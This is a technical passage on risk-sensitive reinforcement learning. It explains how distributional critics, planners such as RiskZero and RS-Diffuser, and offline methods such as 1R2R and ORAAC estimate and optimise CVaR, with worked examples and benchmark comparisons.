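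Fitting the tail fails when the disaster has a different cause from the other poor returns. Suppose each of the 1,000 rollouts above, in which poor returns come from traffic delays, also has a 0.001 probability of a bridge collapse, with a return of $-1{,}000$. The true CVaR at $\alpha=0.001$ is then $-1{,}000$. In the 37% of batches without a collapse, the fit still gives an estimate of about $-57$, because delays carry no information about bridge collapses. If one collapse appears among the hundred poorest rollouts, the fitted shape parameter rises to about 0.48 and the estimate falls to about $-355$, unless the goodness-of-fit test rejects the fit.

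A good fit to the moderate losses cannot rule this out, since the test uses only the losses that occurred. Domain knowledge is needed to judge whether the worst outcomes share a cause with the moderately bad ones. If they don't, and the simulation can control the separate cause, it makes more sense to simulate that cause more often and correct for the oversampling with importance weights, as Greenberg and colleagues did with the braking leader.

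## Predicting the whole distribution of returns

Sorting imagined episodes by return only works if the model simulates each episode to its end, which world-model agents rarely do. DreamerV3, for example, imagines 16 steps at a time and relies on its critic to estimate the return after that. A distributional value head predicts the distribution of the remaining return from any state, so such an agent can calculate CVaR after a short rollout or none at all.

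The value head can also retain rare events. When a batch of imagined episodes happens to miss a hazard, an agent that only sorts that batch cannot account for it. A value head trained on many batches can still assign a small probability to the returns the hazard would cause.

### A Bellman equation for distributions

An ordinary value function satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that the expected return from a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted expected return from the state after it. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding equation for the random return $Z(s,a)$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

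$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}R(s,a)+\gamma Z(s',a').$$

Here $s'$ is the random next state, $a'$ is the action the policy takes there, and $D$ means the two sides have the same distribution. To build the distribution at one state, the agent takes the predicted distribution at each possible next state, multiplies its values by $\gamma$, adds the reward, and mixes the results, weighting each by the probability of its next state.

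In the earlier example, the fast route returns 100 with probability 0.98 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent learns at a junction whether the road is blocked. After the junction, the return is certain, either 100 or 0. Just before it, the return distribution puts 98% on 100 and 2% on 0. Every earlier state on the route has the same distribution, because nothing else is random and there is no discounting. The fast route's distribution at the first decision therefore includes the 2% chance of returning 0, however long the route is.

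Théate and Ernst change only how the agent chooses actions. It maximises a weighted sum of the mean and a tail measure such as CVaR, both calculated from $Z$. With equal weights and $\alpha=0.1$, the fast route scores $(98+80)/2=89$ against 85 for the safe one. The agent prefers the safe route only if the mean gets less than about 28% of the weight.

### Bins and quantiles

A neural network cannot output an arbitrary distribution, so it needs a fixed format. A *categorical* head, as in the C51 algorithm, outputs a probability for each return on a fixed grid. Rewards and discounting shift the target off this grid, so the algorithm projects it back. On a grid with steps of 10, a return of 73 becomes 70 with probability 0.7 and 80 with probability 0.3. The network then trains on these probabilities as in ordinary classification.

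A *quantile* head, as in the QR-DQN algorithm, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. It outputs $N$ values $z_1,\dots,z_N$ at the levels $\tau_i=(i-\tfrac12)/N$, each representing a share $1/N$ of the outcomes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation* (2022) uses a quantile head because it doesn't require choosing a range of returns in advance.

The quantiles come from a lopsided loss. If $u$ is the target minus the prediction, the loss at level $\tau$ is

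$$\rho_\tau(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbf 1\{u<0\}\big|\,|u|.$$

At $\tau=0.1$, the loss is 0.9 for a target one point below the prediction and 0.1 for a target one point above it. The average loss is lowest when a tenth of the targets fall below the prediction, so minimizing it gives the 0.1 quantile. Practical versions smooth the loss's corner at zero error. *Meta-Offline and Distributional Multi-Agent RL for Risk-Aware Decision-Making* (2025) gives the QR-DQN loss, which compares each of the $N$ predictions with each of the $N$ targets $r+\gamma z'_j$, where $z'_j$ is a quantile at the next state.

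To estimate CVaR from the quantiles, the agent averages those with $\tau_i\le\alpha$. The number of quantiles matters a lot here. A perfectly trained head gives these results for the fast route at $\alpha=0.1$, where the right answer is 80:

| Quantiles $N$ | Levels up to 0.1 | Values | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 100 | 100 |
| 32 | 0.016, 0.047, 0.078 | 0, 100, 100 | 66.7 |
| 50 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 | 0, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 80 |

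A head with 10 quantiles misses the disaster because the disaster's probability is below the lowest quantile level. A head with 32 quantiles includes it but overstates its probability, because the lowest quantile represents about 3% of outcomes.

A categorical head with a grid point at 0 and another at 100 can store the probabilities 0.02 and 0.98 exactly. For such unequal weights, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, use an exact formula. Sort the values as $x_1\le x_2\le\cdots$ with weights $w_i$, let $c_j$ be the sum of the first $j$ weights, and let $k$ be the first index at which this sum reaches $\alpha$. Then

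$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\Big(\sum_{i<k}w_i x_i+(\alpha-c_{k-1})\,x_k\Big).$$

For the fast route, this again gives 80.

### What DreamerV3's critic predicts

DreamerV3 has a categorical critic, but the critic doesn't learn the distribution of returns, so replacing the mean of its output with the CVaR isn't enough to account for risk.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, train the critic to predict the distribution of *λ-returns*, which combine imagined rewards with the critic's own earlier predictions. For a rollout that ends at step $T$,

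$$R^\lambda_t=r_t+\gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1}+\lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\big],\qquad R^\lambda_T=v_T,$$

where $c_t$ is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise. Using a prediction as part of a training target in this way is called *bootstrapping*. The crucial term is $v$, which is the mean of the critic's predicted distribution.

Now suppose the junction on the fast route lies beyond the 16 imagined steps. The critic's mean is 98 at the end of every rollout, so every λ-return from the start is 98. The critic learns to predict a return of 98 with certainty for the fast route, apart from some spread over the two bins on either side of 98. CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is then 98 instead of 80, so the agent takes the fast route over the safe one, which returns 85.

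A hazard inside the rollout can also lose much of its weight. DreamerV3 uses $\lambda=0.95$, according to the settings in *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024). If the agent learns at the $k$th imagined step whether the road is blocked, the λ-return gives the actual outcome a weight of $0.95^{k-1}$ and gives the rest to the mean of 98. The CVaR of the λ-return is therefore

$$98-18\times0.95^{\,k-1}.$$

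This equals 80 at $k=1$, 84.8 at $k=7$ and 85.4 at $k=8$. An agent using it would avoid the fast route only if the junction came within seven steps of the hazard. The critic's estimate is correct right before the hazard, when it may be too late to take the other route.

DreamerV3 only needs the mean, and 98 is the right mean, so none of this is a fault in DreamerV3. Hafner and colleagues use a categorical output because it makes learning faster and more stable when returns vary widely in size. MuZero, a game-playing agent that plans with a learned model, has a 601-category value head on Atari games for the same reason. *NPFL139, Lecture 12* notes that this head also trains on bootstrapped returns.

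### Keeping the spread beyond the horizon

To preserve the tail, the target has to end in a random draw from the critic's distribution instead of its mean. *Revisiting Gaussian mixture critics in off-policy reinforcement learning* (2022) does this for one-step targets by drawing returns $z'$ from the critic at the next state and training the current prediction to assign high probability to $r+\gamma z'$. In the example, 2% of the draws would be 0 and the rest 100, so the critic would learn the right mixture and CVaR would be 80 at any distance.

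The λ-return needs a second change because it averages predictions from different steps. The average of 0 and 100 is 50, a return that never occurs on the fast route. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) replaces the average with a random choice. At each step, each sampled return continues along the rollout with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise ends there with a draw from the critic. This makes every target a possible return while keeping the mean the same.

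Multi-step targets for return distributions date back to at least 2017, when *The Reactor* extended C51 to several steps. *The Nature of Temporal Difference Errors in Multi-step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that a related update converges to the true return distribution.

However, Dreamer's successors seem to have kept the mean. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) changes how the world model learns its internal states but keeps the same critic. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) uses DreamerV3's critic settings, and *DiffDreamer* (2026), a system for flying quadrotors, describes the DreamerV3 critic as regressing towards expected returns. No prominent Dreamer-type agent bootstraps from samples or quantiles, although the change is small enough that someone may well have tried it.

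### Whether the learned spread is real

A trained network can predict the wrong distribution even when its training targets are right in principle. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) checks the heads of QR-DQN, C51 and IQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The games can restart from a saved state, so Prasad ran 2,000 real continuations for each of the agent's two best actions and compared their returns with the head's predictions.

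The test focused on states where the head predicted a trade-off, with one action better at some quantiles and the other better at the rest. These are the states where an agent that uses CVaR may choose differently from one that uses the mean. Among the strongest 2% of predicted trade-offs, between 40% and 95% turned out to be wrong when checked against the real returns, depending on the game and the algorithm. The sizes of the predicted and real trade-offs were almost uncorrelated. In some Breakout states, the agent had already lost the ball and all 2,000 continuations gave the same return, but the head still predicted a wide spread.

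The heads did much better in a corridor that Prasad built as a control. At every step, the agent chose between a sure reward of 0.5 and a coin toss with the same mean, and it could see how much was at stake. The same test confirmed 97% of the predicted trade-offs, and the head's CVaR picked the safer action at least 99% of the time. So the heads can learn risk when it is large and visible. In MinAtar, real trade-offs were mostly too small to detect, so the high refutation rate there points more to false alarms than to missed hazards.

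False alarms still matter to an agent that acts on them. Prasad looked at the flagged states where the two actions really differed in CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$. In Breakout, QR-DQN's CVaR picked the safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for the mean. In Seaquest, it picked the safer action 34% of the time, compared with 63% for the mean. The head's output did not show whether CVaR would do better or worse than the mean, and training the agent to maximise CVaR did not fix the problem.

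The same network could fit the true distributions when Prasad trained it on them directly. This suggests that the problem comes from the training process, in which the targets come from the network's own changing predictions. Prasad tested value heads that learned from real experience, so a head that learns from imagined rollouts could have the same problem on top of the model's errors.

### The tail of the episode and the tail of the remainder

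Even with a correct distribution, an agent that picks the action with the best CVaR at each state becomes time-inconsistent, because $Z(s,a)$ covers only the return from the current state onwards. At the closed bridge in the river crossing, it would abandon its plan to take the ferry.

The return distribution also depends on the policy the agent follows later. If an agent learns the distribution while maximising the mean and applies CVaR only when acting, the predicted returns assume that it will ignore risk after the current action. Greenberg and colleagues tried this with QR-DQN in their guarded maze and got a CVaR of −39 at $\alpha=0.05$. When the agent also used CVaR during training, its mean and CVaR were both −32. The standard CVaR gradient had got stuck at the same value, so predicting the whole distribution did not prevent blindness to success.

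Trinh and colleagues avoid the inconsistency by optimising nested CVaR instead. Their planner builds a search tree with a simulator and stores a distribution for every action it tries. It passes only one number up the tree, the average of the actions' CVaRs weighted by how often the search has tried each action. The expected error of this number at the root shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of rollouts. This guarantee applies to nested CVaR, not to the CVaR of the whole episode.

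To optimize the CVaR of the whole episode's return, an agent has to account for the reward it has already earned. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) proposed Trajectory Q-Learning, which predicts the distribution of the return over the entire trajectory, given the history so far.

### RiskZero

*RiskZero* (Yassin and Wen, ICML 2026) applies the same idea to planning in a learned model. Its agent is a version of MuZero, which searches through possible action sequences in an abstract model learned from experience. MuZero's model only has to predict rewards, values and actions. That can be enough for maximising the mean return, but Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) proved in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that a model which gets expected values right may still be inadequate for risk-sensitive planning.

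RiskZero therefore has three heads that output distributions. One predicts the return accumulated since the start of the episode, another predicts the immediate reward for an action, and the last predicts the future return from an abstract state. The accumulated-return head is the new one. For a search that looks $n$ steps ahead from time $t$, the return of the whole trajectory is

$$Z_{\text{total}}=\zeta(h_t)+\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t+i}R(s_{t+i},a_{t+i})+\gamma^{t+n}Z(s_{t+n}),$$

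where $\zeta(h_t)$ is the accumulated return after the history $h_t$. One pass of the search goes like this:

1. Draw $D$ samples of the accumulated return at the root of the tree.
2. Move down the tree, and at each step draw $D$ samples of the immediate reward.
3. On reaching a new state, draw $D$ samples of the future return from there.
4. Add up the first sample from every draw, then the second, and so on, to get $D$ trajectory returns.
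5. Sort them and average the lowest $\alpha D$ to get a CVaR score.
6. Use the score to update the estimates for all the actions along the path.

To draw a sample, the agent picks a random number between 0 and 1 and looks up the corresponding quantile. To use another coherent risk measure, only the weights in step 5 need to change. RiskZero uses a version of tree search called Gumbel planning, which needed fewer quantile samples and less training data than the usual heuristic search.

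Including the accumulated return in the CVaR can reverse a decision. Suppose the agent's past actions have earned 20 or 60 with equal probability, and it now chooses between a sure 30 and a gamble that pays 25 or 60 with equal probability. At $\alpha=0.5$, the CVaR of the future return alone is 30 for the sure option and 25 for the gamble, so the sure option is better. Over the whole trajectory, the sure option gives 50 or 90, for a CVaR of 50. The gamble gives 45, 80, 85 or 120, and the worst half of these averages 62.5, so RiskZero would choose the gamble.

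The search averages the risk scores of different trajectories, which is not the same as computing the CVaR of all trajectories together. In the two-route example, a policy that takes the fast route half the time has an average score of $(80+85)/2=82.5$, but its true CVaR is 76.5. The two numbers agree when the policy is deterministic. Yassin and Wen prove that a deterministic policy is optimal under one criterion exactly when it is optimal under the other. They also prove that the agent's risk values converge to the optimum if its policy has a softmax form and it visits every history with positive probability.

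The average score may also be easier to optimise. If $p$ is the probability of taking the fast route, the average score is $85-5p$, so lowering $p$ always raises it. The CVaR gradient instead pushed a policy that started at $p=0.95$ towards the worse optimum at $p=1$.

For each action, RiskZero's dynamics network predicts a single next state, so no branch of the tree can contain an unlucky transition, and the whole tail of the return distribution has to come from what the heads have learned. According to *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), MuZero trains its reward and value functions on data it collects from the environment, together with the results of its planning. If RiskZero does the same, as seems likely, its reward and accumulated-return heads learn from rewards the agent has received, while its future-return head learns from both real rewards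 and its own predictions of later ones. In that case, however long the search runs, a disaster enters the tail only after the agent has experienced it or something the network treats as similar.

*RiskZero* tests its agent in environments designed for learning risk-sensitive behaviour from pixels and on larger combinatorial tasks. It reports that the agent beat existing risk-sensitive methods in all of them and learned from less data. The sampling procedure also recovered the correct quantiles of the return, which DreamerV3's critic does not do.

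Yassin and Wen limit the method to deterministic transitions, discrete actions and stationary policies, though rewards can be random. The method therefore can't handle the river crossing, where chance decides whether the bridge is open. Stationary policies are a limitation because the best action for static CVaR can depend on the rewards received so far. RiskZero's accumulated-return head takes past states and actions as input, so a lucky agent makes the same choice as an unlucky one unless their observations differ. Yassin and Wen suggest adding information to the state and building on Stochastic MuZero, a version of MuZero whose model includes random transitions.

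### RS-Diffuser

*RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) uses a distributional critic to steer a planner trained on a fixed dataset. The planner is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. It generates the next 32 states, and a separate network then predicts which action would take the agent from its current state to the first planned one.

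The critic takes a partly denoised plan and predicts quantiles of its return. At each denoising step, the agent averages the lowest quantiles to get CVaR, then uses the gradient of CVaR with respect to the plan to shift the plan toward a higher value. The tail level is used only during denoising, so the same model can produce cautious or bold plans without retraining.

Gong trains the critic without bootstrapping, using as its target the discounted return recorded in the dataset from the current step to the end of the episode. This avoids both DreamerV3's averaging and the moving targets that Prasad suspects. But the recorded return depends on the policy that collected the data. If several policies of different quality collected it, part of the predicted spread comes from the differences between them.

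A less obvious problem with scoring a plan made of future states is that the plan can include a lucky outcome the agent can't control. Suppose the junction on the fast route falls within the 32 planned steps. In the data, every trajectory that passes the junction and arrives safely returns 100. The critic can therefore correctly give a plan with a safe arrival a CVaR of 100, and guidance will favour it over the safe route. But an agent that follows the plan still faces a 2% chance of disaster. This critic can therefore miss the risk from random transitions inside the plan, unlike DreamerV3's critic, which misses hazards beyond the rollout.

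Gong's main benchmark avoids this problem. It adds random penalties to simulated walking and running tasks when the agent moves too fast or leans too far, but the physics is deterministic. A critic can learn the spread of these penalties because they vary even when the sequence of states is fixed.

On this benchmark, Gong compared RS-Diffuser with six other methods, including ORAAC and CODAC, two earlier offline methods with distributional critics. The closest competitor was usually UDAC, which uses a diffusion model as its policy. These are the average returns over the worst 10 of 100 test episodes, with standard deviations over five training runs:

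| Task and dataset | RS-Diffuser | UDAC |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 292 ± 21 | 276 ± 29 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | 793 ± 125 | 732 ± 104 |
| Walker2D, medium | 1493 ± 107 | 1368 ± 89 |
| Walker2D, expert | 1406 ± 83 | 1398 ± 67 |
| Hopper, medium | 1590 ± 31 | 1502 ± 19 |
| Hopper, expert | 1475 ± 39 | 1302 ± 28 |

RS-Diffuser is ahead every time, but only the Hopper results are clearly outside the noise.

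Gong also reports results for a third, mixed dataset, but some of them cannot be right as labelled. On Walker2D, RS-Diffuser has a CVaR of 531 and a mean of 377, but the worst tenth of episodes can't have a higher average than all of them. The CVaR is also higher than the mean for every other method on Walker2D and for six of the seven on Hopper. The two columns may have been swapped, or the numbers may come from different evaluations, so these results are best left out of the comparison.

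In two navigation tasks, the direct path to the goal crosses a dangerous region. With a point mass, RS-Diffuser, UDAC and CODAC never entered the region. With a four-legged robot, RS-Diffuser spent 269 time steps there, compared with 292 for UDAC and 1,854 for CQL, an offline method that maximises the mean return.

The tail level $\alpha$ controlled the trade-off between the mean return and the worst returns. On Half-Cheetah with expert data, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.05 raised the average of the worst tenth from 742 to 826 and lowered the mean from 1,463 to 1,361. Guidance at $\alpha=0.1$ scored 793 on the worst tenth, slightly below guidance at $\alpha=0.05$. With perfect quantiles and perfect optimisation, $\alpha=0.1$ should score best on this measure because it targets the worst tenth directly. The difference is well within the noise, but if it is real, the critic may be underestimating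 the tail or the guidance may be too weak to reach the best plan.

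## Sampling bad transitions more often in offline learning

A distributional critic has to learn the tail of the return before an agent can act on it. An agent can instead keep an ordinary critic, which learns only averages, and change the transitions used to train it. If the agent simulates bad transitions more often than its model predicts, the average over the simulated data becomes a risk-averse value.

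The algorithm 1R2R, named after the paper *One Risk to Rule Them All*, samples bad transitions more often in offline reinforcement learning. An offline agent has to avoid both actions with dangerously random results and actions that its dataset barely covers, where the model is probably wrong. Earlier risk-averse methods used a separate technique for each problem. Rigter and colleagues argue that one risk measure can handle both, because it penalises the spread of an ensemble's samples whatever the cause.

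### One objective for randomness and ignorance

The formal version starts from a probability distribution $P(T\mid\mathcal D)$ over the transition functions that could have produced the dataset. Averaging over it gives a single transition function:

$$\overline T(s'\mid s,a)=\int T(s'\mid s,a)\,P(T\mid\mathcal D)\,dT.$$

In practice the distribution is an ensemble of five neural networks with equal weight.

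1R2R looks for the policy with the best nested risk under $\overline T$. The optimal values satisfy the risk-sensitive Bellman equation, which adds a maximum over actions to the earlier recursion for nested risk:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big\{R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{q}\sum_{s'}\overline T(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\,V^*(s')\Big\},$$

where $q$ ranges over the risk envelope for that one transition. The recursion that Hau and colleagues found to be wrong looks similar, but it tried to calculate static CVaR. This one is exact, because nested risk is defined one step at a time.

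Rigter and colleagues illustrate the effect with a one-step problem in which the reward equals the next state. An agent that maximises the mean under the ensemble picks action 1, which lies outside the data. Within the data, action 0.4 has the best average. Optimising CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ instead selects −0.35, where the data is plentiful and the outcomes vary less.

There is a formula for the normal case described earlier, in which the ensemble's samples have variance $\sigma_A^2$ from randomness plus $\sigma_E^2$ from disagreement. If the networks' means centre on $\mu_0$ and the value changes by $K$ per unit of next state, then

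$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=V(\mu_0)-c_\alpha\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2},\qquad c_\alpha=\frac{e^{-\frac12(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))^2}}{\alpha\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The factor $c_\alpha$ is 1.75 at $\alpha=0.1$, 0.80 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.19 at $\alpha=0.9$.

The penalties for the two kinds of uncertainty do not simply add, because their variances are summed under a square root. With $K=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, an action with $\sigma_A=3$ and no disagreement loses 5.3 points, and one with $\sigma_E=4$ and no randomness loses 7.0. An action with both loses 8.8, not 12.3. Awkwardly, a given amount of disagreement therefore deters the agent least where the environment is noisiest. Raising $\sigma_E$ from 0 to 1 adds 1.75 points to the penalty in a deterministic environment but only 0.28 where $\sigma_A$ is already 3. As future work,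 Rigter and colleagues suggest composite risk measures, which would allow a separate level of aversion for each kind of uncertainty.

### From ten candidates to one

To train a policy, 1R2R repeats this procedure:

1. Draw a starting state from the dataset and choose an action with the current policy.
2. Draw $m=10$ candidate next states from the ensemble, each with weight $1/m$.
3. Use the critic to estimate the value of every candidate, and sort them.
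4. Going up from the worst candidate, raise each weight to its limit of $1/(m\alpha)$ until the weights add up to one. The remaining candidates get zero.
5. Sample one candidate with the new weights and add the transition to the synthetic dataset.
6. Continue from that state for up to $k$ steps, where $k$ is 1 or 5.
7. Train the policy and the critic with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, on batches that are half real and half synthetic.

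Suppose the model gives a hazard a probability of 0.02. At $\alpha=0.1$ a single candidate can take all the weight, so the algorithm always picks the worst of the ten. It picks the hazard whenever the hazard is among them, which has probability

$$1-0.98^{10}\approx0.18.$$

The exact envelope would allow 0.20, so ten candidates are nearly enough to get the full tenfold increase.

The experiments used much milder settings, though. Rigter and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and used 0.1 only to evaluate the finished policies. At $\alpha=0.9$ the algorithm drops the best of the ten candidates and picks evenly among the other nine. At 0.7 it drops the best three, and at 0.5 the best five. A hazard with probability 0.02 then makes up 2.2%, 2.9% or 4.0% of the simulated transitions. Half of each batch is real data, which lowers the hazard's share to about 3% at $\alpha=0.5$ if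 both halves cover the same situations. The version they tested therefore mostly discards lucky predictions rather than concentrating samples on disasters.

With the real data included, the critic also no longer solves the risk-sensitive Bellman equation exactly. Rigter and colleagues kept the real data because the results were far worse without it. On one walking task, training on synthetic data alone cut the CVaR score from 46.0 to 1.8. They think the real data limits the damage from errors in the model. They also tried training 20 networks and keeping the best 15, instead of training 7 and keeping 5, and separately tried 50 candidates instead of 10. Each change gave similar or slightly worse results on most of the tasks they tried.

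The actual implementation also differs from the 18% example because each network outputs a normal distribution, which has only one peak. The fast route returns 100 with probability 0.98 and 0 with probability 0.02, so the best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 98 and a standard deviation of 14. A return of 0 is seven standard deviations below that mean, so in practice the agent never samples it, however often it has happened. The fit replaces the rare disaster with moderate variation around the mean. The fitted distribution's CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is about 73, which is more cautious than the true value of 80, but at $\alpha=0.02$ it is about 64, while the true value is 0. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation does not suit environments in which a transition has several distinct outcomes. A model with a more flexible output would fix this without any change to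 the sampling.

### Three noisy benchmarks

Rigter and colleagues evaluate with static CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ because it is unclear how to evaluate nested risk. They normalise the scores so that an untrained policy averages 0 and a policy trained online averages 100.

In *Currency Exchange*, the agent must convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline. The rate starts near 1 and drifts towards 1.5, with random fluctuations. Waiting earns more on average, but the agent may have to convert at a bad rate. The dataset comes from a policy that converts random amounts at random times.

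In *HIV Treatment*, the agent sets the doses of two drugs every 20 days for 1,000 days. The drugs' effectiveness varies randomly at each step. The dataset contains every transition collected while training a policy until it reached about 40% of expert performance.

RAMBO, an earlier algorithm by Rigter and colleagues, trains its model to predict low-value transitions but still maximises mean return. CODAC is a model-free method with a distributional critic.

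| Method | Currency, CVaR | Currency, mean | HIV, CVaR | HIV, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk-averse sampling | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |

On Currency Exchange, risk-averse sampling doubled the score on the worst tenth of episodes but lowered the mean by a fifth. A score of 100 corresponds to 135 units of the second currency, so the worst tenth rose from about 42 units to 86, while the mean fell from 135 to 106.

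This is a real change in behaviour, but the trivial policy of converting everything at the first step does better in the tail. The starting rate has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so this policy averages 100 units overall and 91 in the worst tenth of episodes, for scores of 74.1 and 67.6. CODAC's scores are almost exactly the same, so it has probably learned to convert at once. 1R2R seems to wait a little for a better rate, which raises its mean score by about 5 points and lowers its tail score by about 4.

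The third benchmark, *Stochastic MuJoCo*, uses two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D. A varying horizontal force, like wind, pushes them at every step and may knock them over. The benchmark has two noise levels and three kinds of dataset. *Medium* comes from a half-trained policy, *Medium-Replay* from that policy's whole training history, and *Medium-Expert* from a mixture of half-trained and expert behaviour. The CVaR scores below are averages over both robots and both noise levels. CQL and TD3+BC are model-free methods that maximise the mean return. CQL lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, and TD3+BC keeps the policy close to the data by imitation.

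| Dataset | 1R2R | CODAC | RAMBO | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 31.2 | 32.4 | 25.5 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
| Medium-Replay | 42.9 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 31.5 | 29.6 |
| Medium-Expert | 36.6 | 36.5 | 25.6 | 58.9 | 58.5 |

Rigter and colleagues conclude that 1R2R does best on Medium and Medium-Replay, but the averages support this only for Medium-Replay. On Medium, 1R2R averages less than CQL, mostly because it scored 19.4 on Walker2D with high noise, where CQL scored 43.1. The two score about the same on the other three Medium tasks.

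On Medium-Expert, two methods that ignore risk beat 1R2R by more than 20 points on a measure of risk. Rigter and colleagues point to earlier findings that model-based methods do less well on datasets that mix several kinds of behaviour.

They also tested replacing CVaR with the Wang risk measure, which lowers the weights of good outcomes gradually instead of cutting them off. This version performed similarly to the CVaR version on Currency Exchange but worse on average on Stochastic MuJoCo, perhaps because it still trains on some over-optimistic predictions. They recommend CVaR by default.

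Two features of the design limit how far these results apply to real use. First, Rigter and colleagues chose $k$ and $\alpha$ separately for each dataset by running the trained policies in the real environment and keeping the best setting. They also tuned the competing methods online, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but an agent that must learn offline because trials are dangerous can't be tuned this way. Second, the datasets come from the same noisy environments as the tests. They include many examples of the wind and the varying drugs, so the benchmarks don't test how the methods handle hazards missing from the data.

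### Risk aversion or general pessimism

Risk-averse sampling can improve the worst episodes by making the agent choose actions with less variable outcomes, or by stopping it from relying on a bad model, which should help good and bad episodes alike. The average return is a rough way to tell which happened, because it usually falls somewhat when the agent avoids randomness and should rise when the agent avoids model errors.

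By this test, the gain on Currency Exchange comes from risk aversion, because the mean fell as the tail improved. 1R2R also kept nearly all of the gain with a single model, when there was no disagreement between models to avoid. RAMBO, which plans for the worst plausible model, scored about the same as the version of 1R2R without risk-averse sampling. Such methods guard against epistemic uncertainty, but, as Rigter points out, they still maximise the mean within that model and so are neutral towards randomness.

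The results on HIV Treatment were quite different. Risk-averse sampling raised the mean by 17 points and the tail by 13. Without it, training became unstable in some of the five runs, which lowered both averages. RAMBO, which has no aversion to randomness, came within 1.4 points of 1R2R in the tail and 0.2 on the mean, so general pessimism about the model explains almost all of the improvement on this task.

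The original versions of the robot tasks are deterministic, so any benefit from risk-averse sampling must come from pessimism. When Rigter and colleagues removed the risk-averse sampling, the critic's values diverged on three of the twelve datasets. Little pessimism was needed, since the best $\alpha$ was 0.9 on nine of the twelve.

On Stochastic MuJoCo, the two effects are hard to separate, but much of the gain seems to come from pessimism there too. On the Medium-Replay dataset for Hopper with high noise, risk-averse sampling raised the CVaR score from 30.5 to 51.4 and the mean from 48.4 to 114.3. Training diverged on three of the Walker2D datasets without risk-averse sampling.

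Rigter and colleagues regard it as an advantage that 1R2R treats uncertainty the same way whatever its source, since a bad outcome is bad either way. That is fair, but it leaves the user with a single setting for both kinds of risk. A user who raises $\alpha$ to accept more exchange-rate risk also makes the agent less cautious about errors in its model. All of the pessimism also depends on the networks disagreeing where the model is wrong, which they sometimes don't.

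### Risk-averse methods without a model

Model-free methods train only on recorded transitions, so they have no simulated next states to reweight. They need another way to keep the agent from choosing unfamiliar actions.

ORAAC, the earliest of them, comes from Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*. One network imitates the actions in the dataset, and a second adds a limited adjustment that raises the CVaR predicted by a distributional critic:

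$$\pi(s)=b+\lambda\,\xi(s,b),$$

where $b$ is an imitated action, $\xi$ is the adjustment and $\lambda$ limits its size.

The tests use the same kind of robot tasks with random penalties as Gong's benchmark. When the Half-Cheetah robot exceeds a speed limit, for example, it loses 70 points with probability 0.1 at each step. Armengol Urpí and colleagues also tested a version that maximises the mean and one that maximises CVaR without the imitation network. These are the average returns over the worst tenth of episodes:

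| Task and dataset | ORAAC | Maximising the mean | Without imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 214 | 66 | −55 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | 595 | 556 | 3 |
| Walker2D, medium | 751 | 31 | 55 |
| Walker2D, expert | 1172 | 773 | 54 |
| Hopper, medium | 1416 | 1008 | 71 |
| Hopper, expert | 980 | 606 | 474 |

Maximising CVaR without imitation fails in ORAAC because its critic learns how much returns vary in the data, and nothing makes that predicted spread grow where the data runs out. 1R2R relies on risk aversion alone, but it uses an ensemble to make the predicted spread grow there.

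ORAAC also had a higher average return than the version that maximises the mean on five of the six datasets. Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute part of this to longer episodes, since a cautious robot falls less often and keeps collecting rewards. They also think a risk-averse objective makes the policy more robust when it moves away from the data. So this gain, too, does not come only from trading average return for safety.

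A small driving task with no offline restriction did show a clear trade-off between average and worst-case returns. An agent that maximised the mean scored 79.8 on average and 15.6 in the worst tenth of episodes. The risk-averse agent kept to the speed limit and scored 48.0 on both. A third agent optimised CVaR but assumed that returns were normally distributed, so it underestimated the chance of heavy penalties and drove as fast as the mean-maximising agent. Normal transition models cause the same problem in 1R2R, but here the effect on behaviour was measured.

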